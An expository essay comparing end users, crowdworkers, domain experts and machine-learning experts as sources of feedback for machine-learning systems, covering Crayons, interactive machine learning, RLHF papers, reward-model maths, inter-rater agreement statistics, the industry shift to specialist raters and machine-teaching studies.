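# End Users, Crowdworkers and Domain Experts as Providers of Feedback to Machine-Learning Systems

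## Who gives feedback, and what each of them knows

Many machine-learning systems learn from human judgement as well as from raw data. Feedback providers are the people who label photographs, rate answers, correct mistakes, demonstrate tasks or write down what a good result must contain, and an algorithm adjusts a model to fit their feedback. End users teach or rate a system that they themselves will use. Crowdworkers do short paid tasks under a company's instructions, and the company hires them without regard to what they know about the subject. Domain experts have professional or advanced academic knowledge of what they judge, as a physician does of a diagnosis. Machine-learning experts know how learning systems respond to data. Research on how these groups teach goes back to the early 2000s, when people trained small systems for themselves. Developers of large language models took up the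 same questions later, when they began paying people to compare their models' answers and then hired specialists to do it.

In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen (2003) present Crayons, one of the small systems, which they built for designers who wanted a program to respond to a camera image, for instance by following a hand or the spot of a laser pointer. Such a program needs a classifier, a function that assigns every pixel to a class such as "skin" or "background". In Fails and Olsen's experience, adjusting a classifier by hand could take weeks or months and required knowledge of image processing that few interface designers had.

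With Crayons, the designer loads some pictures, gives each class a colour and paints a few strokes over the parts that belong to it. The program trains a classifier on the painted pixels and overlays its predictions on the whole picture as a transparent tint. If the tint marks part of a hand as background, the designer paints skin there and retrains the classifier. Fails and Olsen thought this loop would work only if retraining took one to three seconds. To reach that speed, they accepted a weaker learning algorithm, a decision tree with split points only in the middle fifth of each feature's range. They reported that users still got a good classifier sooner because they could correct it more often.

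Fails and Olsen tried the tool on four problems that they had already solved by conventional programming. Five briefly trained users worked on each problem until the classifier matched 98% of the pixels that the researchers had classified by hand. The laser spot took 39 seconds on average, a robot car about a minute, paper cards two and a half minutes and skin just over five. Fails and Olsen acknowledged that five people are too few for statistical significance. The comparison with weeks of programming rests on their own experience, since no control group wrote classifiers by hand. The hand-marked pixels also came from the training images, so the 98% does not measure performance on new footage. They also observed that users who painted a little, looked at the result and corrected it finished sooner than those who painted laboriously before looking, and that users who tried to outguess the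 algorithm took longer than those who let it run.

Crayons let people who knew nothing about machine learning train a classifier, provided that the screen showed them its errors. They still needed to know the subject well enough to recognise those errors, but anyone can see where a hand is. Crayons therefore leaves open what happens when users cannot recognise a mistake.

### Four kinds of knowledge

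The Crayons users were novices in one respect and fully competent in another, so "expert" and "novice" are poor labels for feedback providers. Four kinds of knowledge matter, and a person can have any of them without the others.

End users know what they want the system to do. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter knows which sentence has to stay, while a stranger who rates the result has to guess. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in the training of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The labellers had not written most of the prompts, so the researchers asked them to infer what the customer had meant and to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. The paper acknowledges that a labeller's reading could differ from the customer's intention.

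*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a case in which different people had the subject knowledge and the knowledge of how the system learns. Machine-learning practitioners were helping biochemists sort proteins into groups by structure. The biochemists could see that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small, but they could not work out how to change the algorithm's settings to fix the problem. The practitioners could change the settings but could not tell a good grouping from a bad one.

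Of the four kinds of knowledge, one is knowledge of the labelling instructions, which can change during a project. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when it conflicted with other criteria, as it does when a customer asks for something harmful. For the final evaluation, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same answer to the same request could therefore deserve different judgements at different stages, and labellers could not work out which rule applied from medical training or programming experience.

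| Feedback provider | Own goal | Subject | How the system learns | Labelling instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Knows it, though perhaps not precisely | Varies | Usually little | Usually has none and sets the standard alone |
| Crowdworker | Has to infer someone else's | Not a condition of hiring | Usually little | Learns them for the job |
| Domain expert | Knows it only when also the user | Strong | Usually little | Has to learn them like anyone else |
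| Machine-learning expert | Knows it only when also the user | Varies | Strong | Often writes them |

One person can hold several of these roles. The biochemists were domain experts and also the people who wanted the protein groups. Amershi and colleagues describe a professional cellist who trained a program to recognise her bowing gestures, which made her an end user with deep subject knowledge. The program's errors showed her that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. A software engineer who rates code for a model that she also uses at work is both a domain expert and an end user, and if she builds models herself, she is a machine-learning expert too.

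### Two ways to arrange the training

How much each kind of knowledge counts depends on when people see the model and what they can do about it. In the protein project, the practitioners made a grouping, met the biochemists to hear their objections, adjusted the settings and brought a new grouping to the next meeting. They found this so slow that they later wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

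That later arrangement is interactive machine learning, a term that, according to Amershi and colleagues, Fails and Olsen brought into the study of human-computer interaction. It runs as follows:

1. The person gives the system a few examples, labels or constraints.
2. The system updates the model at once and shows what the model now does.
3. The person looks for errors and gives new input where they occur.
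4. The system updates again, and the person stops when the result is good enough for the purpose.

Amershi and colleagues stress that each update is small as well as fast. When only one thing has changed, a person can connect the change in the output to what they just did, and can steer by trial and error without knowing how the algorithm works. Some researchers go further and treat choosing and explaining examples as a skill in its own right, which they call machine teaching.

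Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, keeps the person much further from the finished model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. They gave contractors one or two sentences about each task and asked them to choose between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A choice took three to five seconds, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of such feedback were enough for most of the tasks. The appeal of the method was that people can recognise a good backflip by a robot without being able to perform or program one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, then applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues to instructions of almost any kind. For a language model the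 pipeline looks like this:

1. The developers collect prompts. For InstructGPT most came from customers of OpenAI, and labellers wrote the rest.
2. Labellers write good answers to some of the prompts, and the developers train a language model to imitate them.
3. The model produces a pair of answers to a further prompt.
4. A labeller chooses the better answer, and the record of that choice is a preference label. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at once, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.
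5. The developers use the preference labels to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score.
6. A reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that its answers score higher. The developers subtract a penalty as the model drifts away from the one that imitated the labellers, partly because the reward model's scores are less trustworthy for answers unlike those it was trained on.
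7. The developers can collect new comparisons from the improved model and repeat the process.

Training InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts in step 2, 33,000 for the reward model, and 31,000 in step 6. Step 6 used no human labels because the reward model, rather than labellers, scored the outputs.

A person painting with Crayons can see within seconds whether the program has misinterpreted a stroke. A labeller in the RLHF pipeline makes a choice and moves on to the next pair, and any misunderstanding is trained into the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this problem in an earlier summarisation project, whose labellers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Rather than make the process more interactive, they sent labellers large batches of comparisons and retrained between batches. They treated the mismatch as a lack of knowledge of the labelling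 instructions, so they focused on detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular comments on each labeller's work. This seems to have worked, since labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

A separate question is whose goal the model ends up serving. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

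### From choices to scores

A preference label contains no score, only a winner, so the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. Christiano and colleagues took theirs from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. In the form that suits a pair of answers, A and B, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and P is the probability that a labeller chooses A. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that labellers will choose A in about 73 comparisons out of 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings likewise gives the probability of a win.

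Training uses the formula in reverse, to find unknown scores from known labels. The algorithm adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the labels. It does this by reducing a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. A choice of B changes the scores much more, moving them towards each other. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change none of them. Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

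The basic rule assumes that labellers almost never err when one answer is far better. Christiano and colleagues doubted this, so they built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This caps the predicted probability of choosing the better answer at 95%, however large the gap in quality, and limits how much one careless click can distort the scores.

The formula has no term for who made the choice. Unless the developers add their own weighting, a cardiologist's label on a question about heart medication counts the same in the loss as a crowdworker's. If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer A, the reward model learns the same one-point gap whether each of them was slightly unsure or 27 of them knew something the rest did not.

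### What agreement measures

Developers often have no answer key for checking their labellers' judgements, so they compare labellers with one another. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Other measures count only agreement beyond what chance would produce. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group who did not, even though only the first group had passed a screening test. The higher figure need not mean better labels, since people who apply one simple rule, such as choosing the more polite answer, can agree more often than people who weigh politeness against accuracy.

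Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that raters who pay no attention will still coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement)

Suppose two raters compare the same pairs of answers. Each chooses answer A 80% of the time, and they agree on 80% of the pairs. If they chose independently, both would choose A on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both would choose B on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these raters are little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

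*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical medical case in which correcting for chance lowers the score much less. Two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is about 52% and kappa is 0.69. Raw agreement is only five points higher than in the example with answers A and B, but kappa is nearly twice as large because neither obstetrician favours one category so heavily.

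Kappa also depends on how one defines chance agreement. Cohen's version calculates it from how often each rater gives each answer. Vanbelle and colleagues describe another version that treats chance as a fair coin toss, which would give the two raters who favour answer A a score of 0.60 instead of 0.375 on the same data. Readers often interpret kappa using Landis and Koch's verbal bands, which label 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study, uses these bands but also calls them arbitrary.

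Cohen's kappa in this form suits choices between categories. For numerical ratings, such as marks from 1 to 7, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. When raters mark answers, the variance of interest is the real variance in quality between answers, and the rest is noise from the raters. If the real variance is 4 and the noise variance is 1, the coefficient is 4/5, or 0.8. If the same raters mark more similar answers just as carefully, so that the real variance is 1 and the noise variance is still 1, the coefficient falls to 0.5.

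The intraclass correlation has a consistency version, which ignores a constant offset between raters, and an absolute-agreement version, which counts it. If a strict physician marks every answer exactly one point below a lenient colleague, their agreement is perfect on the consistency version and less than perfect on the absolute-agreement version. The offset is harmless for ranking answers, but it matters if a developer keeps only the answers that score above 5.

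None of these statistics measures accuracy. Two raters who share a false belief about a drug dose will agree on it, and their shared error will raise their kappa. Fails and Olsen could test accuracy because they had already classified the pixels by hand, and anyone could have checked their work by looking at the picture. For a summary or medical advice, someone must first establish the right answer, and crowdworkers who lack subject knowledge cannot do that by agreeing with each other.

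## How language-model developers moved from general crowdworkers to specialists

The first developers to train models on human preferences needed raters with little subject knowledge, because they picked tasks that almost anyone could judge. Five papers from 2017 to 2022 describe whom the developers hired, how they chose them and how much the raters agreed. By 2025 some developers were paying physicians, bankers and scientists instead, and the public evidence only partly explains why.

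### Who rated the models from 2017 to 2022

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew neither the simulated robots nor the learning algorithm, and gave them simple rules to compensate. For two of the robots, the rule was to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, with height breaking ties. For the Atari games, contractors had to play for five minutes before judging. The researchers gave the feedback themselves for two robot tasks, because time was short, and for new behaviours that no existing score covered, including the backflip. The demonstration that people can teach a behaviour they can only recognise therefore relied on machine-learning experts who knew exactly what they wanted.

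Christiano and colleagues reported no agreement rate, but they could check the labels more directly because a program can compute the true score on the standard tasks. For comparison, they trained the same agents on artificial labels that always favoured the higher-scoring clip. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the artificial ones to just as efficient. On the games, human labels often did about as well as an artificial set 40% smaller. The researchers suspected that human error, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of work explained the shortfall. Human labels clearly did better on one robot task, apparently because the researchers had told contractors to prefer a robot that stood upright, and not because of anything the contractors knew about robots.

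In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text. Freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read a passage and picked the best of four continuations or summaries. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labellers, using the researchers' instructions and 50 to 100 worked examples. It then took items on which these labellers agreed, mixed them into the freelancers' ordinary work as test questions, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. A freelancer could therefore pass by agreeing with the trusted labellers, even if the trusted labellers were wrong.

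Disappointing labels from this earlier project led Stiennon and colleagues to manage their workforce closely. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a general assistant at Anthropic and managed their raters less closely. Their crowdworkers talked with a model and chose the more helpful of two responses. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke harmful responses and judged those too.

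| Project | Workers | Screening | Training | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | No headcount; contractors and some of the researchers | None described | Short task descriptions; five minutes of play for Atari games | None |
| Ziegler and colleagues | No headcount; freelancers through Scale AI | Hidden test questions | Written instructions and worked examples | Best of four: 38% (sentiment) and 46% (summaries) between labellers; 62% and 61% between researchers |
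| Stiennon and colleagues | No headcount, but 36 people thanked by name; Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | Speed and agreement with researchers in a paid trial | Practice with immediate feedback, chat room, office hours, video calls | Best of two: 72% between labellers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40; Upwork and Scale AI | Handling of sensitive prompts; agreement with researchers | Onboarding, detailed instructions, chat room | 72.6% between training labellers |
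| Bai and colleagues | About 20 people produced most of the data; Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Quality of the workers' conversations with the model | Light; workers applied their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful" | About 63% between researchers and crowdworkers |

The raw percentages are hard to compare because a random choice matches another rater's 25% of the time with four summaries and 50% of the time with two. If chance means an even pick among the options, Ziegler and colleagues' labellers have a kappa of 0.17 for sentiment and 0.28 for summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers 0.44, and Ouyang and colleagues' 0.45. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers reach 0.26 against the researchers. Ziegler and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about its percentages. Its appendix reports 38% and 46% agreement between labellers, and 44% and 38% between labellers and researchers, but the main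 text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between labellers and researchers.

Even after this correction, the items differ in difficulty. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of pairs when they judged alone and about 95% when they discussed the pairs first. The discussion gave them a shared reading of the criteria in the labelling instructions, but no new knowledge of Reddit posts.

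Screening also differed. Ouyang and colleagues chose labellers partly for their agreement with the researchers, while Bai and colleagues ignored agreement and selected workers whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. That choice would be expected to lower agreement, so the 63% rate does not by itself show that their crowdworkers were careless. Selecting for agreement may not help the model either. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model did not improve when they left out the labellers who agreed least with others, and that it got worse when they dropped labels given with low confidence. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but it tripled the cost of each label, and the researchers usually collected only one.

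None of these screening procedures tested knowledge of a subject. Of the 21 labellers who answered a survey by Stiennon and colleagues, most had an undergraduate degree and more than a quarter had a master's or a doctorate, but the work did not require what they had studied. The researchers used only posts from Reddit forums that the general population could understand, and about two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. Some raters did become experienced at following labelling instructions, and at least six of the contractors whom Stiennon and colleagues thank by name appear again in the acknowledgements of Ouyang and colleagues.

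The prompts became much broader with InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues could no longer choose only tasks that suited their labellers. They generally told labellers to skip an evaluation if they lacked the expertise for it. Skipping avoids bad labels but leaves gaps in the training data where prompts require subject knowledge. Some labellers also used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak.

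### The specialist contractors

The most explicit public example of this change is xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and calls its raters tutors. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had dismissed about 500 tutors, roughly a third of its annotation team. The company told staff that it was scaling back generalist tutor roles and would speed up the hiring of specialists. It also announced plans to expand its specialist team tenfold, in fields such as science, finance and medicine, but the planned headcount is unclear without the team's starting size.

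Other developers hire specialists through data companies. Mercor, one of the best known, recruits professionals and supplies them to AI developers by the hour. In October 2025, when investors valued it at $10 billion, it claimed to have more than 30,000 contractors, to pay them over $85 an hour on average and to pay out more than $1.5 million a day. The work therefore seems to be occasional, since $1.5 million at $85 an hour pays for about 17,600 hours, or some 35 minutes a day for each of 30,000 people. The hourly rate is far above what the early papers assumed. Christiano and colleagues priced the five hours of labelling behind an Atari agent at the US minimum wage, or about $36, whereas five hours at Mercor's average would cost $425.

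Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers at $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models of transactions such as stock-market flotations. Junior bankers normally do this kind of work, which is far more specialized than choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post.

OpenAI's papers show that it has used professionals to create tests for language models. For *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025), 262 physicians helped write the criteria for scoring a model's answers to health questions. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations. Because both papers concern test data, they don't show how many specialists produce OpenAI's training data or what share of the human feedback comes from them.

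The market figures have a similar weakness. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Surge AI, another supplier of human data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. This total does not separate revenue from physicians' work from revenue from general raters' work, so growth in the whole industry does not show that expert feedback has grown.

### Three possible causes

One explanation is that models overtook general raters on hard tasks, so the raters could no longer tell which answer was better. *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023), a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, offers some support for this. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, despite having web access and spending more than half an hour on a typical question. GPT-4 answered 39% correctly, and experts in the field 65%. A non-expert who cannot find the right answer in half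 an hour will presumably struggle to pick the better of two long answers to the same question.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this explanation. Rein and colleagues built the set from questions that experts could answer and outsiders could not, so the gap between the groups partly reflects that selection. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one, which was the premise of RLHF from the start. The explanation fits difficult questions in science and medicine well, but it doesn't justify using specialists for ordinary letters and summaries, where general raters can still see what matters.

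Ouyang and colleagues' labellers also found that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for the older GPT-3. The tasks, such as summarising a text, called for answers containing only information from the input. A careful reader can check this without knowing the subject, by comparing the answer with the input. The same labellers would have had much more trouble checking an unsupported claim about a drug.

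The second explanation is that AI feedback took over the simpler judgements and left the difficult ones to people. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human preference labels for helpfulness but replaced the human labels for harmlessness with the judgements of a model guided by written principles. This is evidence that AI feedback replaced some human feedback, but the judgements it took over were not always simple, since deciding whether an answer is harmful can be hard. Harmlessness suited AI feedback because the researchers could state the standard in writing and have a model apply it.

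Stiennon and colleagues had already found signs that a model could stand in for one general rater. On news summaries, which it had not trained on, their larger reward model predicted labellers' preferences 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. If a model predicts a crowdworker's choice about as well as another crowdworker would, a further label of the same kind adds little. This does not mean that people were unnecessary, because the reward model learned to predict preferences from human labels.

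AI feedback can explain why xAI dismissed generalists, although no public evidence establishes that this was the company's reason. AI feedback alone cannot explain the hiring of specialists, because a developer that automates the cheap labels could save the money instead of spending it on specialists.

The third explanation is that developers began to train models for professional work. About 46% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data asked the model to generate text, 12% asked open questions and 11% asked for brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues reported that code made up a tiny minority of the training data. They also listed medical diagnosis among the uses where developers should deploy language models only with great care or not at all. OpenAI's assignment for bankers, which paid $150 an hour for building financial models, suggests that the company wanted its language models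 to do professional work.

This is the best supported of the three explanations, because the purpose is clear from the tasks. It overlaps with the first, since general raters are most likely to miss errors in professional work. One way to separate the two would be to check whether developers also use specialists for the everyday prompts of 2022, as they would have to if general raters had fallen behind on every kind of task. The fields that xAI named suggest that the need for specialists is narrower.

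Cost probably made the move to specialists easier. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues reported that data collection and training runs for InstructGPT together cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. A developer in this position could afford expensive labels and had little to gain from buying more cheap ones.

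### What a purchase does not prove

Developers' purchases of expert data, sometimes offered as proof that it works, are only partial evidence. Companies that spend this much presumably test what they buy, and they probably wouldn't keep ordering useless data. But a developer may also buy because competitors do, because its customers want to hear that physicians checked the medical answers, or because it needs test questions that its current model cannot answer. Those test questions could be excellent and still leave the model unchanged.

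When a developer hires specialists, it usually changes other things too, and any of these changes could explain an improvement in its model. Specialists receive harder prompts, spend longer on each one and often write a full solution where a crowdworker made a choice. A fair comparison would give specialists and general raters the same prompts, instructions and total budget, train one model on each set of labels, and have people who know the right answers judge both models without knowing which is which. The budgets should be equal because one specialist hour at Mercor's average rate costs as much as nearly twelve hours at the US minimum wage. For that money, several general raters could each judge the same item, or one could spend much longer looking things up.

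Testing whether a labelling budget was well spent was hard to afford even when labels were cheap. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to know whether their labellers would have helped more by writing summaries than by comparing them. To find out, they would have had to spend an equal amount of labeller time collecting high-quality demonstrations, which they judged too expensive. Their paper therefore shows that comparisons helped, but not that they were the best use of the money. The same question remains open for specialists, whose time costs more.

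### Borrowed, rediscovered or merely similar

Researchers in interactive machine learning had studied people as teachers for more than a decade before developers applied RLHF to language models. The reference lists of RLHF papers help test the claim that RLHF researchers ignored this work and later had to rediscover it.

The claim is wrong for 2017. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, in which a person compares an agent's behaviour and the system learns a reward from the comparisons. Their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson and colleagues (2012). Christiano and colleagues also specified that they had people compare short clips instead of the whole runs used by Akrour and colleagues, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as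 much human time. They also used feedback from real people, whereas Wilson and colleagues had tested their method only on simulated feedback.

Christiano and colleagues also cited TAMER, Knox and Stone's framework for shaping an agent's behaviour through a human trainer's signals of approval and disapproval. TAMER, too, learns a model of the human's reward, but Christiano and colleagues distinguished their work by its scale, since TAMER dealt with much simpler settings in which an agent could learn the desired behaviour relatively quickly. Other systems in their review, such as one by Pilarski and colleagues for training a prosthesis controller, learned only while a person was giving feedback. An Atari agent needs thousands of hours of play, more than any trainer could sit through. A separate reward model solves this problem because it supplies rewards in the person's place.

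Christiano and colleagues cite the TAMER papers of Bradley Knox, who also co-wrote *Power to the People*, an article on interactive machine learning, but they cite neither that article nor Crayons. They adopted methods for learning from a person's signals but left aside the research on how interfaces help people teach, except for a few systems in which users steer a search by choosing what they like.

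The later papers by Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues, and Ouyang and colleagues do not cite TAMER, *Power to the People* or Crayons. All three cite the 2017 paper and have Paul Christiano as an author, so they do inherit from the earlier work, but indirectly. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model instead to research on ranking search results, some of which learned from the links that users clicked. Those end users gave feedback without knowing that they were training a system.

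Shifting standards are the problem that language-model developers are most likely to have rediscovered independently. In interactive machine learning, "concept evolution" means a change in a labeller's idea of a category during labelling. Ziegler and colleagues noticed something similar in an early version of their task, where labellers' marks from 1 to 10 drifted as the model's output changed. Stiennon and colleagues checked for what they called "labeler drift". In most batches, they included comparisons between a summary from a fixed model and one written by a person, and the labellers' preference stayed roughly constant. They cite no earlier work on the problem, though they may have known of some. Their term is also somewhat broader than concept evolution, because a workforce's standards can drift when new people join, even if nobody changes their mind.

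Collecting fresh labels during training resembles the quick retraining in Crayons, but it is probably not another rediscovery. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that feedback has to continue alongside training. Ziegler and colleagues found that, for nearly two thirds of the articles, raters preferred summaries from a model trained with fresh labels. In both cases the reward model needed examples of the agent's latest behaviour, whereas Crayons retrains quickly for the user's benefit.

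Continuous collection caused trouble because, by the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting labels in batches, which leaves time to check them, and noted that Li and colleagues had reached similar conclusions about dialogue systems in 2016. Bai and colleagues later settled on updates about once a week. Weekly updates keep the reward model current but are of little use to a rater who wants to know whether the system has understood.

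The charge of neglect fits best where the papers discuss how to design feedback. Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that labellers might edit answers or write critiques, and called the design of labellers' interfaces "an interesting human-computer interaction problem". They listed it among the open questions but cited none of the work that interactive machine learning researchers had done on it since Crayons.

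## Choosing what to teach: examples, tests and knowledge of the learner

Much of the research that the RLHF papers passed over concerns how people choose examples. InstructGPT's labellers seldom had to choose them, because most of their prompts came from customers. But someone who trains a classifier for their own use has to decide what to show it, when to look for harder cases and when to stop. These decisions depend on how the system learns, so subject knowledge alone is a poor guide to them.

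Suppose a program has to pick out news articles about travel. It scores each article from 0 to 1 and counts everything above 0.5 as travel. A person explaining the category to a colleague would point to typical pieces, such as hotel reviews. But once the program has learned from a few hotel reviews, it may score the next one at 0.98, and labeling that one changes very little. An article about an airline strike with a score of 0.52 is more useful, because its label affects how the program treats similar borderline articles. A match report about a football team on tour is also useful if the program scores it at 0.9, because it exposes a confident mistake. The program also needs many examples of articles about other subjects, which the colleague would not need.

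### How experienced teachers choose examples

In *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019) studied six people who already had this kind of knowledge. All six belonged to a research group that had developed the principles of machine teaching, and each had more than a year's practice. The task was to build a classifier for articles about film and television in 35 minutes, using a collection of 90,000 news articles and blog posts. Two or three days later, the researchers replayed the recordings to the experts and asked them to explain their decisions.

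The experts used a tool called MATE. They could label an article as belonging to the category or not, or postpone the decision. They could also explain their labels by writing lists of keywords, which the program used as features, the properties on which it bases its predictions. After each change the program retrained and displayed the labelled articles that it still got wrong. MATE offered six ways to fetch the next article:

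- by keyword
- at random
- with a score near 0.5
- containing a word from one of the teacher's lists
- probably misclassified, judging by a comparison with a second, simpler model
- classified by the program as belonging to the category

Wall and colleagues divided the experts' work into four phases:

1. **Cold start.** Five of the six began with keyword searches to find articles about film and television, and three drew random articles to collect varied counterexamples. All of them wrote rough keyword lists and paid little attention to errors.
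2. **Boundary.** While the program still separated the two classes poorly, the experts fetched articles with scores near 0.5 and labelled those.
3. **Challenge.** Once the classes were well separated, the experts tried to break the model. They looked for articles that it misclassified and often switched between ways of fetching them, to keep the examples varied.
4. **Testing.** The teacher adds no labels or keywords and counts how many articles in an unseen batch the program has correctly placed in the category.

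After the cold start, the experts could move back and forth between the other phases. Only one of them ran a test. The others agreed that testing was important but did not have time for it, so the fourth phase reflects what they advised more than what they did.

The experts also generally tolerated errors on up to a fifth of the labelled articles, and none of them tried to fix every mistake at once. When they fixed one, they gave the program a reason as well as a label. If it mistook a White House press release for an article about film, for example, an expert might write a list of political keywords. If they could not decide on an article's label, or could not explain the label with keywords, they postponed the article so that the program would not learn from it.

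### Were the novices' models comparable?

For a second study, Wall and colleagues turned these habits into on-screen advice. A notification might suggest labelling ten articles with scores near 0.5, or switching to another way of fetching articles. A researcher watching the session sent the notifications according to fixed rules, though participants thought the software sent them.

The researchers recruited 24 people with little or no knowledge of machine learning, showed them about 15 minutes of training videos and had them pass a quiz, which they could retake any number of times. Each person had 45 minutes to build a classifier for articles about travel and tourism. Some of the novices, chosen at random, received the notifications. Three machine-teaching experts did the same task without the notifications.

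| Group | Labels (mean) | Keywords (mean) | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 91 | 131 | 0.294 |
| Guided novices | 72 | 61 | 0.240 |
| Unguided novices | 64 | 70 | 0.224 |

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of articles the program calls travel that really are about travel, and recall is the share of all travel articles that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

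Even the experts' models were poor, as Wall and colleagues had expected after such a short session. The experts' median F1 was close to 0.29, the score of a program with 29% precision and 29% recall.

The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the novices' models as "comparable to those built by MT [machine teaching] experts". The evidence for this is weak. The only significance test of model quality compared the guided and unguided novices (p = 0.34) and left out the experts. With 24 people in two groups, the test could reliably detect only a very large difference, so the result does not show that the guidance was useless. The experts' median is one person's score, because there were only three experts, and Wall and colleagues call this group an "anecdotal baseline". The unguided novices' median was 24% below the experts' and the guided novices' was 18% below, but three experts are too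 few to tell whether that gap is real.

Low scores also make the groups look more alike than they might after a longer session. The articles came from sources in eight categories, including travel. If travel made up an eighth of the collection, a program that labelled every article as travel would have a precision of 0.125, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.22, about the same as the unguided novices' median. The paper does not give the actual share, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that an F1 in this range is weak evidence of a teacher's skill.

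Most people can recognise a travel article, and participants who were unsure could ask the researchers whether an article belonged. This largely removed differences in subject knowledge and made the study a reasonable test of knowledge of the learner. For the same reason, the result doesn't carry over to tasks where the labels are difficult, such as sorting medical records by diagnosis.

The study shows that people can use a machine-teaching tool after very little training. Some unguided novices did not know what to do once the program fitted all their training labels, which is where an expert would begin the challenge phase. Participants who wrote more features tended to get worse models, with a correlation of -0.47. Wall and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a program fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

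The benefits of guidance are less certain than the abstract suggests. Neither of the reductions it reports, in users' perceived mental demand and effort, was statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, the median for mental demand was 3.5 with guidance and 5 without, and the median for effort was 4.5 with guidance and 5 without.

### Typical examples and easy tests

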